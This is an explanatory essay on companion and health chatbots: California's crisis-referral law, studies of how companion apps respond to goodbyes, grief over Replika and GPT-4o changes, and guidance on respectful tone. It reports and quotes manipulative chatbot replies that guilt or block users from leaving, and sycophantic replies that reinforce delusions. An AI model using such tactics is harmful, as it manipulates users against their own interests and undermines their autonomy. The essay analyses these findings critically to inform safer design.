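Since January 2026, California has required operators of companion chatbots to refer suicidal users to crisis services. Under section 22602(b) of its Business and Professions Code, as quoted in LegiScan's *Bill Text*, an operator may not let a companion chatbot engage with users without maintaining a protocol for preventing content about suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm. When a user expresses thoughts of suicide or self-harm, the protocol must include "a notification to the user that refers the user to crisis service providers", such as a hotline or text line. The operator must also publish details of the protocol on its website.

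From July 2027, operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they have issued, according to AGORA's *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)* (2025). People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, according to Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025).

The referral clause requires a notification but doesn't specify its tone or what should happen if the user declines. A chatbot would seem to satisfy it by giving a hotline number and then dropping the subject, or by repeating the number ten times. The yearly count has a similar weakness because it records how many referrals a company issued, not whether anybody used them.

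A further law, SB 1119, amends the same section. Governor Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026, with OpenAI's support. Lecher reports that it sets time limits for minors, requires safety plans, and obliges operators to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. An alert could bring help to a teenager who would never have called a crisis line, but it could also discourage teenagers from confiding in the chatbot. A professional in Tang's study described clients who said after an intervention that they would never disclose anything again because they didn't want another call to the police. A therapist can try to rebuild that trust in the next session, but a teenager who feels betrayed by a chatbot can switch to another one.

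## Goodbyes and the loss of a familiar persona

Some companion chatbots make it awkward for users to leave. Others change or disappear while people still want to use them, because the company has updated the model, removed a feature or closed the service.

### Replies that delay a goodbye

Some people say goodbye to a chatbot before closing the app. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found a farewell in 12% to 23% of conversations, depending on the chatbot, and in over half of some of the longest ones.

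They then tested how six popular companion apps respond to farewells. In each of 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the app and then sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". The abstract refers to "1,200 real farewells", but the apps' replies were real and the farewells were simulated by GPT-4o.

Two of the researchers read the replies and looked for six tactics: suggesting that the user was leaving too soon, hinting at something they would miss, claiming to be hurt, pressing them for an answer, ignoring the goodbye, and holding them back by force, usually in role-play. They found at least one tactic in 59% of replies from PolyBuzz, 57% from Talkie, 31% from Replika, 26.5% from Character.AI and 13.5% from Chai. They found none in replies from the sixth app, Flourish, which is designed for wellbeing.

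The latest version of the paper gives an average of 37.4% across the five apps other than Flourish. Including Flourish would lower it to 31%. An earlier version gave 43%. The current version doesn't explain the change, but leaving Chai out of the published counts gives 43.4%, so the older average may have covered only four apps.

These percentages cover replies of very different severity. The most common tactic, used in about a third of the manipulative replies, was suggesting that the user was leaving too soon, but a friend might say "You're leaving already?" out of politeness. The audit can't show whether companies intended these replies or whether the models picked them up in training.

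### What the tactics do to people

In the main experiment, 1,161 US adults chatted for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion chatbot that ran on GPT-4. They then sent a prewritten farewell and received either a neutral reply or one of five manipulative ones. After that, they could leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a later experiment, 1,137 other adults read a similar exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The table shows the average results.

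| Tactic | Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds stayed | Would stop using the app (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | "Goodbye and take care." | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Something to miss | "But before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Force | "No, you're not going." | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Pressure to answer | "Wait, what? You're just going to leave?" | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
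| Leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Claim to be hurt | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

Some of these replies were longer in the experiment, and the neutral reply in the last column was "Okay. That's all for now".

The paper's headline result is that manipulative replies raised engagement by "up to 14×". That figure seems to count only the increase, since people whose reply hinted at something more sent about 16 times as many messages as those who got the neutral reply. The ratio is large partly because hardly anyone writes after an ordinary goodbye. In absolute terms, the hint kept people chatting 82 seconds longer.

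Curiosity explained much of that hint's effect. Anger led people to send more messages after all five manipulative replies, but it didn't explain why they stayed longer. Angry users may have written a quick retort and left. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained any of the effects.

De Freitas and colleagues also read 250 of the conversations that had continued. In three-quarters of them, the person repeated that they wanted to leave. About 43% answered politely, some even after the chatbot described grabbing them by the arm. One person reassured the chatbot that it had "been more than enough". People who find it hard to disappoint others may be especially easy to keep in a conversation this way, though the study didn't test that.

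Hinting at something more was the most effective tactic, yet it made people no more likely to want to quit the app, so a company has little commercial reason to avoid it. People rated it as more manipulative than the neutral reply, however, and according to a summary of the research by the HBS AI Institute (2026), curiosity is less likely to keep users in a chat when they see a manipulative motive. Warning people about this tactic might therefore help.

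*When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026) reports that most American bills on chatbot safety take a different approach and require transparency, such as regular reminders that the user is talking to software. Michal Luria of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Karpas that almost all users already know this. Such reminders would not stop a chatbot from hinting at a secret to keep someone from leaving.

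More than 3,300 adults took part in the experiments, but the researchers didn't select them for loneliness, distress or use of companion apps. Their average age was between 42 and 46, and they had known Jessie for a quarter of an hour at most. A further experiment found that the hint worked equally well after five minutes and after fifteen, so it doesn't need an established relationship. We can infer little from this about someone who has talked to the same companion every night for a year. Guilt had no effect on people who had just met Jessie, but it could give that person a strong reason to stay, and a lonely user might enjoy being asked to. The researchers leave adolescents and people attached to a companion to future work, and they didn't measure whether anyone felt worse the next day.

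### When the chatbot ends the conversation

A chatbot can also end a conversation itself. The previous section described the worry that an automatic safety cut-off may feel like abandonment. Anthropic let two of its models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, end conversations mainly to protect the models themselves, in case they have welfare that abuse could harm, though it stressed that it is highly uncertain whether they do.

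Anthropic directs Claude to end a chat only when a user asks it to, or as a last resort after several attempts to redirect a harmful or abusive conversation have failed. Claude is not supposed to end a chat when someone may be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. After a chat ends, the user can't add to it, but can immediately start a new one or edit an earlier message and continue from there.

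These rules avoid the worst case, which is locking a suicidal person out of the conversation. But the exception depends on Claude recognising the risk. Someone who is drunk, manic or newly bereaved may be abusive for an hour without mentioning suicide, and could look like the kind of user the feature is for. Anthropic expects such endings to be extremely rare, but its announcement gives no figures on how often they happen or how users react.

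### Replika's change in 2023

On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could see sexual content. Replika responded by removing erotic role-play for users worldwide. Companions that had flirted the day before answered "let's change the subject". Users didn't know the reason for the change or how long it would last, and Reddit moderators began posting links to suicide prevention hotlines.

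*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) compared 12,793 posts from Replika forums in January and February 2023. After the update, posts per day quadrupled, and the share that software classed as negative rose from about 25% to 38%. There was no similar rise in the same weeks of 2022 or after a later Replika update, so the season or routine complaints about updates are unlikely to explain it.

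The evidence on mental health is weaker. Posts containing phrases such as "I want to die" rose from 4 (0.13%) to 63 (0.65%). When two of the researchers read 100 posts that seemed to concern serious mental health effects, only 34 explicitly described such struggles, though in 32 of those the user blamed the changes to Replika. People who post on a Replika forum are also more attached to the app than most users, so although the posts show that some people were badly hurt, they can't be used to estimate what share of users were.

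Many of these people stood to lose a close relationship. In a survey of 101 Replika users recruited from Reddit, participants felt closer to their companion than to a close friend, though not as close as to a close relative. The researchers cite an earlier case study that lists people with few offline friends and people going through hard times among typical users.

Seven weeks after the change, Replika let anyone who had joined before February return to the old version. De Freitas and colleagues tested this remedy by asking 320 users of various companion apps to imagine that an update had made their companion cold, and to rate how much they would mourn on a 100-point scale. The average was 51 without an option to go back and 39 with one. It was 8 among people who imagined an update that changed nothing and offered no such option. The option therefore removed only about a quarter of the mourning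 that the cold update added.

Offering the option when nothing had changed raised mourning from 8 to 16, perhaps because the offer made people suspect a hidden difference. Improvements can also feel like a loss. In another imagined update, the only change was that the companion understood language better, and mourning was 21, compared with 14 for no change. Mourning reached 40 when the improved companion could also be in love with hundreds of other users at once.

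A companion's loss of memory can hurt users as much as a change in its manner. *Companion AI and Ethical Design* (2026), a study of a Replika forum, describes users' grief after a December 2020 update erased their history with their companions, in some cases built up over months or years.

### Endings people choose

Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *"Death" of a Chatbot*, studied posts about such losses in five Reddit communities for users of AI companions. About a tenth of a random sample of 500 posts discussed one. People who saw their companion as very human tended to grieve more intensely. Those who ended the relationship themselves showed more closure than those who had it ended for them, though people who decide to leave are probably readier for the loss. Leaving by choice could still be painful. One married man deleted an app because he was spending too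 much time in its fantasy world, and wrote that he felt "empty" and "broken" afterwards.

Users who thought a change could be undone often got stuck trying to fix their companion. This is compatible with the experiment in which an option to go back reduced mourning, because the participants knew the option existed, whereas users who rewrite prompts hoping the old personality will return don't know whether it will. A company that can restore a persona should tell users how and when. If it can't or won't, saying so may spare them weeks of trying.

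### The removal, return and retirement of GPT-4o

Users of general-purpose chatbots can feel similar grief. GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026). OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT and, during the launch demonstration, asked it to write its own eulogy.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the backlash over the loss of GPT-4o. About 27% showed attachment to the model as a companion or something similar. Other posts came from people who had built their work around it and objected to losing it without notice. Both groups were angry that they had no choice. One user wanted "to be able to pick who I talk to", and another called the company's attitude condescending. A Japanese user quoted in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025)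 described the old model as "like a friend of my heart" and said they had cried all morning.

OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying users. It handled the final retirement differently, giving users 15 days' notice. OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. It said it had brought the model back because some users needed time to move their work and preferred its "conversational style and warmth". It added that newer models now had better personalities and settings for warmth and enthusiasm, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. It acknowledged that losing the model would "feel frustrating for some users".

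The 0.1% figure is a weak measure of how many people cared about GPT-4o, because the model was no longer the default and OpenAI had restored it only for paying users. Even 0.1% of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users could be several hundred thousand people. The word "frustrating" also describes losing a tool better than losing a confidant.

OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* explains that users kept their old conversations but that newer models now answer in them. The persona in those conversations has therefore changed. OpenAI had named GPT-5.1 as one of the models it improved in response to users who liked GPT-4o, but anyone who switched to it lost it on 11 March, less than four weeks after GPT-4o was retired.

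When OpenAI removed GPT-4o for the second time, it gave users notice, a reason and a partial replacement, none of which they had the first time. This was better practice, but nobody has shown that it reduced distress. The people still using GPT-4o in February 2026 had already lost it once and were probably among the most attached, so comparing reactions to the two removals would not show whether it did.

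Keeping a persona unchanged can also be unkind, as the criticism of GPT-4o's sycophancy suggests. If a chatbot encourages delusions or agrees with dangerous guesses, the company should change it even though some users will grieve.

### Character.AI's young users and its sale

Changes meant to protect users can also hurt them. Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended chat after a 14-year-old user's suicide. Poonsiriwong and colleagues consider the ban necessary but report that several users experienced it as "absolute hell". *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers and companion chatbots, found that some users supported stronger protection for minors but wanted time to adjust and alternatives.

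Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and has chosen a buyer for its platform, subject to a court hearing on 7 and 8 December. Adults' accounts, characters and chat histories would move to the new owner, but under-18s' accounts would not, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Before the auction, 42 state attorneys general tried to block a sale over the privacy of children's data, as Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*. Adults would keep their characters, but a company they never chose would hold their private conversations.

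### What a good ending needs

The table sets out what a user needs from each kind of ending and how far researchers have tested it.

| Ending | What the user needs | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| The user says goodbye | A short farewell with no hook, question or claim to be hurt | Tested on adults in general, who left sooner; effects on wellbeing and on vulnerable users untested |
| The chatbot ends the chat | A warning, a reason and a way to start again; no ending if the user may be at risk | Partly in use at Anthropic; effect on users untested |
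| The company changes the persona | Notice and an explanation | Users ask for both; effect on distress untested |
| | Access to the old version | Reduced mourning in an imagined scenario |
| | Memory and chat history that carry over | Reports of grief when they are lost; untested as a remedy |
| The company removes the persona | Time to adjust, a clear final date and other sources of support | Users' requests and design prototypes only |

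A good farewell can still be warm. If a user who has mentioned a scan tomorrow says they are going to bed, the chatbot can reply "Good night. I hope the scan goes well" and let them go. The exception is a goodbye that may signal suicide, such as "Goodbye, and thank you for everything" after an evening of talk about hopelessness. Asking directly about safety would delay that user's exit, but for the user's benefit rather than the company's. The farewell experiments didn't include such a case, so they don't support a ban on every question after a goodbye, and such a ban could do serious harm.

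Providers should tell users in advance what will change and what will stay the same. A notice could read, "From 1 March, Sam will run on a new model and may sound different. Your chats and saved details will stay. You can keep using the old version until 1 June." There is no good evidence on how much notice is enough. Fifteen days may be plenty for someone who uses a chatbot to draft emails but far too short for someone who confides in it every night.

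It is also unclear whether the persona should say goodbye itself. Poonsiriwong and colleagues criticise companies for leaving users with abrupt silence or boilerplate announcements. One of their prototypes is a cloud-shaped companion whose limited lifespan users know about from the start. It is meant to prepare people for the ending and direct them towards human relationships, though the researchers offer it as a starting point for discussion. A farewell in character might comfort some users, but it could also make the loss feel more like a death, particularly if the chatbot claims to be sad or afraid. Until someone tests this, it would be safer for the company to explain the change in its own name and let users choose whether to have a last conversation.

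## Designing a respectful tone for health chatbots

The research supports seven principles for a health chatbot's tone, though the evidence is much stronger for some than for others. The table lists the reason for each principle, the kind of evidence behind it and its drawbacks.

| Principle | Reason | Main support | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Address the user as a capable adult | Patronising words offend people and can make them doubt themselves | Experiments, nearly all with human speakers | Loses endearments that some people enjoy |
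| Change the format without thinning the content | Users can't ask about facts they don't know are missing | An audit of disability disclosures with weak controls; caregivers' comments | Full answers take longer to read |
| Respond to stated feelings and do not assume them | Unneeded comfort implies that the user has lost control | Complaints, interviews and one small experiment | Misses some hidden distress |
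| Ask before simplifying or advising | Advice based on a guess can be useless or dangerous | Interviews with child-safety practitioners | Delays the answer and may collect private details |
| Be warm without agreeing to falsehoods | A frightened person may act on false agreement | Experiments on models and on users | Some users will find the reply less comforting |
| Pair any limit with an explanation and a next step | A bare refusal can feel like blame | Interviews and expert opinion | Makes replies longer |
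| Let the user choose the tone, except where safety is at stake | People disagree about how much warmth they want | Surveys and interviews | A setting chosen on a good day may not suit a bad one |

### Detail, warmth and disclaimers

*Factors Shaping Trust and Satisfaction With AI Medical Chatbots* (Huang, Cecil and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 191 American caregivers, is relevant to most of these principles. GPT-4o answered questions about children's infections in four styles: brief, formal, evidence-based and empathetic. Each caregiver read two answers to each of three questions, rated them and wrote comments.

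The most common complaint, in 120 of 415 negative comments, was that answers were too long, but 116 complained that detail was missing. Caregivers who asked for detail wanted to know which symptoms to watch for, when to see a doctor, why the advice made sense and where it came from. They rarely wanted a longer answer. A chatbot can therefore cut background and repetition, but it should keep warning signs and reasons. Some caregivers suggested a short first answer with the option to ask for more. That works only if the short answer includes anything urgent, because a worried parent may not know what to ask next.

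Before reading any answers, nearly half of the caregivers rated empathy as having low or very low importance. Yet when they judged the answers, each extra point they gave for warmth was associated with 48% higher odds of a better overall rating. People who like an answer may rate everything about it generously, so this doesn't prove that adding warmth would please them. But the difference between what caregivers said and how they rated answers suggests that a company shouldn't set its chatbot's tone just by asking people what they value.

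The caregivers agreed less about warmth than about any other quality. They criticized answers as cold in 77 comments and as too empathetic in 37. Eighteen caregivers rejected any show of empathy from AI. One said that in an urgent situation they didn't want a chatbot to sound like "a friend at a kitchen table", because that made the information less believable.

This disagreement is the best argument for letting users choose. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), which reviews research on how people want assistants to communicate, likewise found that the better setting usually depends on the request, the situation or what the user already knows. One student Sehgal and colleagues interviewed for *Designing Mental-Health Chatbots for Indian Adolescents* (2025) wanted to choose whether the chatbot acted as a friend, an expert or a mentor, and another wanted a chatbot with no name or avatar.

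A tone setting should change only the chatbot's wording. A blunt chatbot should still ask about suicide when there are signs of risk, and a warm one should still tell the user that chest pain could be serious. Users should also be able to change the setting during a conversation.

The caregivers also disagreed about disclaimers. Many welcomed "I am not a doctor" when an answer dealt with doses or serious symptoms. The same sentence seemed patronising or dismissive when attached to basic facts, and one caregiver felt that the chatbot "didn't have time to take my question seriously". A chatbot should therefore state its limits where they affect what the user does next.

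Warm wording can also promise too much. In *Who Cares?*, Branch and Covaci compared warm and plain replies that GPT-5.2 wrote to the same messages. In one message, a user asks whether the chatbot is their daughter and can come and sit with them. The warm reply says it isn't the daughter and can't come, but offers to "stay here" while the user calls someone. Branch and Covaci argue that a person with dementia might take in the offer but miss the correction, so a plainer reply may be safer. They didn't test this on users.

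When a hospital's or insurer's chatbot says it is sorry about the institution's own decision, such as a rejected claim, it seems to side with the patient against the institution it represents. Clearly explaining the reason for the decision, the deadline and how to appeal would probably be more respectful.

### How real projects set their tone

Several teams have developed their chatbot's tone by showing drafts to patients and clinicians. Sharp, Dwyer and colleagues (2025), in *Co-design of a single session intervention chatbot for people on waitlists*, worked with seven psychologists and ten Australians who had recovered from an eating disorder. Their chatbot leads someone waiting for treatment through one session of about 30 minutes, which ends with a small goal such as eating breakfast every day. The team wrote every line in advance, mainly for safety, because an earlier eating-disorder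 chatbot, Tessa, had given harmful dieting advice after gaining a generative AI feature.

The psychologists and the people who had been ill both wanted the chatbot to validate users' feelings and show them that they weren't alone. The psychologists also wanted it to offer hope, and one suggested "This might be really challenging, but the good news …". That line is risky if the user hasn't said that anything is hard. The people who had been ill cared more about being able to speak openly, and they asked for breaks and a clear statement at the start that the chatbot was a robot. The finished prototype asks, "Are you okay to continue?", which checks on users without telling them how they feel.

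Some participants thought the session felt "unfinished", and one couldn't tell whether it was over. They suggested closing with validation and a reminder of the person's reasons for recovery. They approved of a more abrupt ending for emergencies, in which the chatbot stops the session, sends the user to hospital and alerts their doctor. But they were not in crisis when they tried the prototype, and members of the design team ran the workshops, which may have discouraged criticism.

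Nicoletti, Rizzi and colleagues (2025), in *Prevention of Postpartum Depression via a Digital ACT-Based Intervention*, tested an Italian prototype chatbot called REA with 19 mothers, midwives, psychologists and communication experts. The 16 who completed questionnaires gave it an average of 3.8 out of 5 for empathy and listening, and 4.3 for vocabulary. The researchers compared these scores with the midpoint of 3, which is a low standard. REA didn't analyse what people typed, so the empathy ratings were for scripted replies. One mother noticed that it seemed unable to understand users' thoughts and emotions.

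Midwives found REA's language clear without being simplistic, but one doubted that the content would suit immigrant women or women with little schooling. The participants averaged almost 18 years of education, so the study can't show whether this doubt was justified. One psychologist thought the videos seemed to be for children and teenagers. Companies that remove baby talk from a chatbot's text should therefore check its pictures and videos too.

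For younger users, the best evidence comes from Cha, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "I Can't Help with That"*. They interviewed 19 American social workers, therapists and other practitioners about chatbot replies to invented messages from young people in trouble. Many disliked it when the chatbot gave advice before asking any questions. For example, one reply told a child without enough food to talk to a parent, which could backfire if the child was hungry because of the parent's addiction.

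A chatbot's questions can be intrusive, and children may not realise how much they are revealing. One practitioner suggested that instead of asking a child's age, the chatbot could explain which help is available at which ages and let the child work out what applies.

The practitioners also said that accurate words can drive a young person away. A 14-year-old who believes they are in a loving relationship with a 33-year-old probably won't call a sexual assault hotline, because they don't think of what is happening as assault. Words such as "abuse" and "neglect" can have the same effect. The chatbot still has to make clear that the relationship isn't okay, and one practitioner praised a reply that did so in words a child could understand.

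In one scenario, a young person mentions failing a test and asks where to find high bridges. A chatbot that responds only to stated feelings might give directions, because the person hasn't mentioned suicidal thoughts. When the context suggests danger, the chatbot should ask directly whether the person feels suicidal. No young people took part in this study, so its findings reflect what experienced adults expect young people to feel.

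Other projects have reached similar compromises. The people who helped design *An Evidence-Based AI Virtual Assistant for Young People* with ADHD wanted it to be friendly but professional, with humour only where appropriate. People with depression in Hong Kong who tested the chatbot in *From Needs Assessment to Pre-Trial Specification* valued its local communication style, which a tone copied from American products would lack.

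### Why a checklist isn't enough

Haran, Thatikonda and colleagues (2026), in *A Checklist for Trustworthy, Safe, and User-Friendly Mental Health Chatbots*, turned findings from 43 studies into yes-or-no items. Several concern tone. A chatbot should respond with empathy, avoid triggering users during sensitive discussions, personalise its replies, build rapport and make its limits clear.

The checklist's aims are sensible, but a bad reply can still earn a "yes." For example, "Oh, sweetheart, that must be so scary" expresses empathy, so it could pass the first item even though it is condescending. The checklist also recommends delays that mimic natural conversation, which might make a chatbot more pleasant but could irritate someone who needs an answer urgently.

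Haran and colleagues tried the checklist on Woebot, a mental health chatbot, and found that empathy and transparency were hard to judge with a yes or no, so they suggest rating such items from 1 to 5. Their account of the trial relies on material published by Woebot's makers and quotes none of the chatbot's replies, so it is a better test of the company's openness than of the chatbot's tone. The checklist helps a team make sure it has considered each subject, but the team still has to read real conversations.

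### Where users and clinicians disagree

Users and clinicians disagree most clearly about how often a chatbot should remind people that it is software. Practitioners in Cha's study wanted it to disclose its limits throughout a conversation, while many caregivers in Huang's found routine disclaimers repetitive or insulting. A reasonable compromise is for the chatbot to say it is software at the start, and again if the user seems to mistake it for a person or is about to rely on it for something it can't do. The wording also matters. One practitioner warned that a harsh reminder, in effect "I'm not your friend, go away", could make a young person more anxious.

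Clinicians also disagree with each other. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) trained three psychiatrists to use the same scoring guide and had them rate 360 chatbot replies about mental health. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and anything under 0.40 counts as poor, their agreement was 0.20 on empathy and 0.09 on whether the reply made its limits clear.

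The psychiatrists disagreed about what makes a good reply. One gave 92% of the replies the same low score for limits, because so few told the user they were talking to an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if the reply didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. A third cared most about whether people would seek help, and worried about replies "so cold or generic that the person closes the chat". They disagreed most about replies that risked reinforcing hallucinations or supporting suicidal thoughts.

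Three psychiatrists are too few to show how divided the profession is in general, but the study does show the danger of averaging expert scores. If one psychiatrist gives a reply 4 for good reasons and another gives it 2, the average is 3, a score neither of them gave. A company should look at why its experts disagree, choose a standard openly and keep the individual scores.

Professional guidance on tone is brief. *Principles for Relational Safeguards in AI Mental Health Tools*, from the British counselling body NCPS, advises that these tools be supportive and not directive, and that sessions have clear openings and closings. "Not directive" mainly means that a chatbot shouldn't write treatment plans or replace therapy, so this doesn't rule out telling someone to call an ambulance. NCPS's *Briefing Note AI and Mental Health* adds that people whose chatbot always validates and never challenges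 them may feel supported without practising agency, the sense that they can influence their own lives. This supports combining warmth with honest disagreement, although it is expert opinion and not a test result.

### Revising a reply to a frightened patient

Suppose a patient writes, "The clinic wants me back after my mammogram and I'm terrified. I can't feel a lump, so I could skip it, couldn't I? If I do go, what will they do? I use a screen reader."

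A poor reply might be: "Oh, sweetheart, take a deep breath! You know your own body, so if you can't feel a lump, I'm sure it's nothing. They'd only take some special pictures anyway. Why not have a nice walk? I can't give medical advice, so please consult a healthcare professional."

The table revises it one principle at a time.

| Principle | What is wrong | Revision |
|---|---|---|
| Capable adult | "Sweetheart" and "special pictures" suit a small child | Drop the pet name and write "X-ray images" |
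| Format, not content | It leaves out the ultrasound and the possible needle test | Name all three tests in plain sentences that a screen reader can handle |
| Stated feelings | "Take a deep breath" tells the patient to calm down | "I'm sorry, that's a frightening thing to be waiting for." |
| Ask first | It recommends a walk that nobody asked about | "Would you like more detail about any of the tests first?" |
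| Warmth without falsehood | It agrees that no lump means no cancer | "Please do go, because screening can find cancers that are too small to feel." |
| Limit and next step | It refuses without a reason, after already giving bad advice | Explain that the chatbot can't see the images, and offer help with questions for the clinic |
| Choice of tone | Everyone gets the same gushing manner | Leave out the sympathy for a patient who has chosen a brisk tone, but keep the advice to go |

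The revised reply reads: "I'm sorry, that's a frightening thing to be waiting for. Please do go, because screening can find cancers too small to feel. Most people who go back don't have cancer, but it takes more tests to be sure. The clinic may take more X-ray images, do an ultrasound scan or use a needle to take a small tissue sample. I can't see your images, so I can't tell why the clinic wants to see you again, but the staff can explain. I can help you write down your questions. Would you like more detail about any of the tests first?"

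This reply is 104 words long and the poor one is 46, and some of Huang's caregivers would object to the extra length. The advice to attend comes early so that a patient who stops reading after two sentences still sees it. Mentioning the needle may frighten some patients, but they asked what would happen, and finding out at the clinic could be worse. Nobody has tested this reply on patients, so it illustrates the principles but doesn't show that they work.

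### Testing replies with and without a disclosure

A company can check whether its chatbot talks down to people by asking it the same question after different personal details. For example, the company might ask about an antibiotic's side effects after "I'm dyslexic" and again after "I'm left-handed". Neither detail is a reason to leave out a side effect, so both answers should list the same ones.

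Replies vary from one attempt to the next, so the company has to send each version of the message many times. Suppose doctors list ten facts that every answer should include, and the replies average 8.1 of them when the message contains "left-handed" but 6.4 when it contains "dyslexic", a loss of 1.7 facts. If two batches of "left-handed" replies differ by only 0.2, chance is unlikely to explain the loss. The disability audit described earlier lacked this comparison.

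Someone also has to read a sample of the replies, since software often misses condescension in friendly wording.

### Auditing whole conversations

A chatbot can give a series of kind replies that together do harm. Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, built an audit called SIM-VAIL to detect this. A language model plays a user with one of five vulnerabilities: depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder or insecure attachment. The user also has one of six aims, such as getting the chatbot to confirm a distorted belief, to offer reassurance or to become a close companion. The researchers tried every combination three times on each of nine chatbots:

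5 vulnerabilities × 6 aims × 9 chatbots × 3 runs = 810 conversations

Each conversation lasted up to ten exchanges, but ended sooner if the model simulating the user flagged the chatbot as having failed. Another model scored the chatbot from 1 to 10 on 13 kinds of risk, including encouraging dependence, reinforcing false beliefs and playing down symptoms.

Concerning chatbot behaviour was most common with simulated users who had psychosis or mania, and it increased as conversations went on. Replies to the same kinds of request were less concerning when the simulated user had no mental health problem. The worst results came when support reinforced the user's particular problem. For example, validation comforts many people but can strengthen a delusion.

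Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average score for concerning behaviour (1.02), followed by GPT-5 (3.02), and Grok 4 had the highest. Claude models also simulated the users and did the scoring. When GPT-5 was used for both instead, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 1.9. The researchers conclude that favouritism doesn't explain its lead, but they compare the 1.9 with the 3.02 that GPT-5 got from a Claude judge, and the two judges may use the scale differently. All nine chatbots are now out of date. Newer versions generally did better than older ones from the same company, except for Grok.

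In a further experiment, the researchers replaced the first seriously concerning reply in a conversation with a safer one and let the conversation continue. Over the next five exchanges, the chatbot's replies were less concerning by an average of about 0.4 points. The improvement was small, but it came from changing a single message, so it makes sense to look for early mistakes.

To validate the scoring, 27 clinicians supplied 488 ratings of individual exchanges. The automated judge's scores correlated with the clinicians' ratings at 0.49, while clinicians' ratings of the same exchange correlated with each other at 0.41. The automated judge was therefore about as good as a second clinician, which is a modest standard given how much clinicians disagree.

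Automated judges can also be too lenient. In the *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025), which describes a similar test for suicide risk, clinicians rated chatbot behaviour as actively damaging 7% of the time, but an early automated judge never did. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) reports that the judge in a later version agreed closely with clinicians. A company that changes its judge or its scoring guide should compare the judge's ratings with clinicians' ratings again.

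SIM-VAIL's simulated users were told to provoke failures, so its scores don't measure how often chatbots fail in ordinary use. It also focuses on psychiatric risk. A company that wants to test for respect would need to add scores for whether the chatbot patronises users, leaves out information or gives reassurance they didn't ask for, and include calm users who only want information.

### Ratings from patients, and what happens later

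People who have lived with the illness can notice things that clinicians and software would miss. They should chat with the chatbot rather than only read transcripts, which can give a different impression. *Why Bother Me Again?* describes an experiment by Liu and Sundar (2018) that added a sentence of sympathy or empathy before the same health advice. People who read the conversation found the chatbot more caring with most versions of the sentence, but the sentence had no overall effect on people who chatted with it live.

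Testers should rate respect separately from warmth. The panel should include both people who have recovered and people who are currently ill, with a clinician available.

Small panels are good for improving drafts, but they can't show that a tone is safe for everyone because they can easily miss a problem. Suppose 4% of users would find a phrase insulting, roughly the share who objected to the name Ebony in the breast-screening experiment. The chance that a panel of 17, the size of the eating-disorder project, includes none of them is 0.96¹⁷, or about 50%. A panel would need about 75 people to get that chance below 5%.

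Measuring satisfaction isn't enough either, because people in earlier experiments trusted a sycophantic chatbot more and were more eager to use it again. A better trial would randomly assign patients to two tones with the same medical content, then measure distress, loneliness and dependence on the chatbot after a week and after a month. It should follow up people who stop using the chatbot, since it may have offended them, and report results separately for those who were most distressed at the start. It should also record what patients did, because the most important result for the patient with the mammogram is whether they went back to the clinic.
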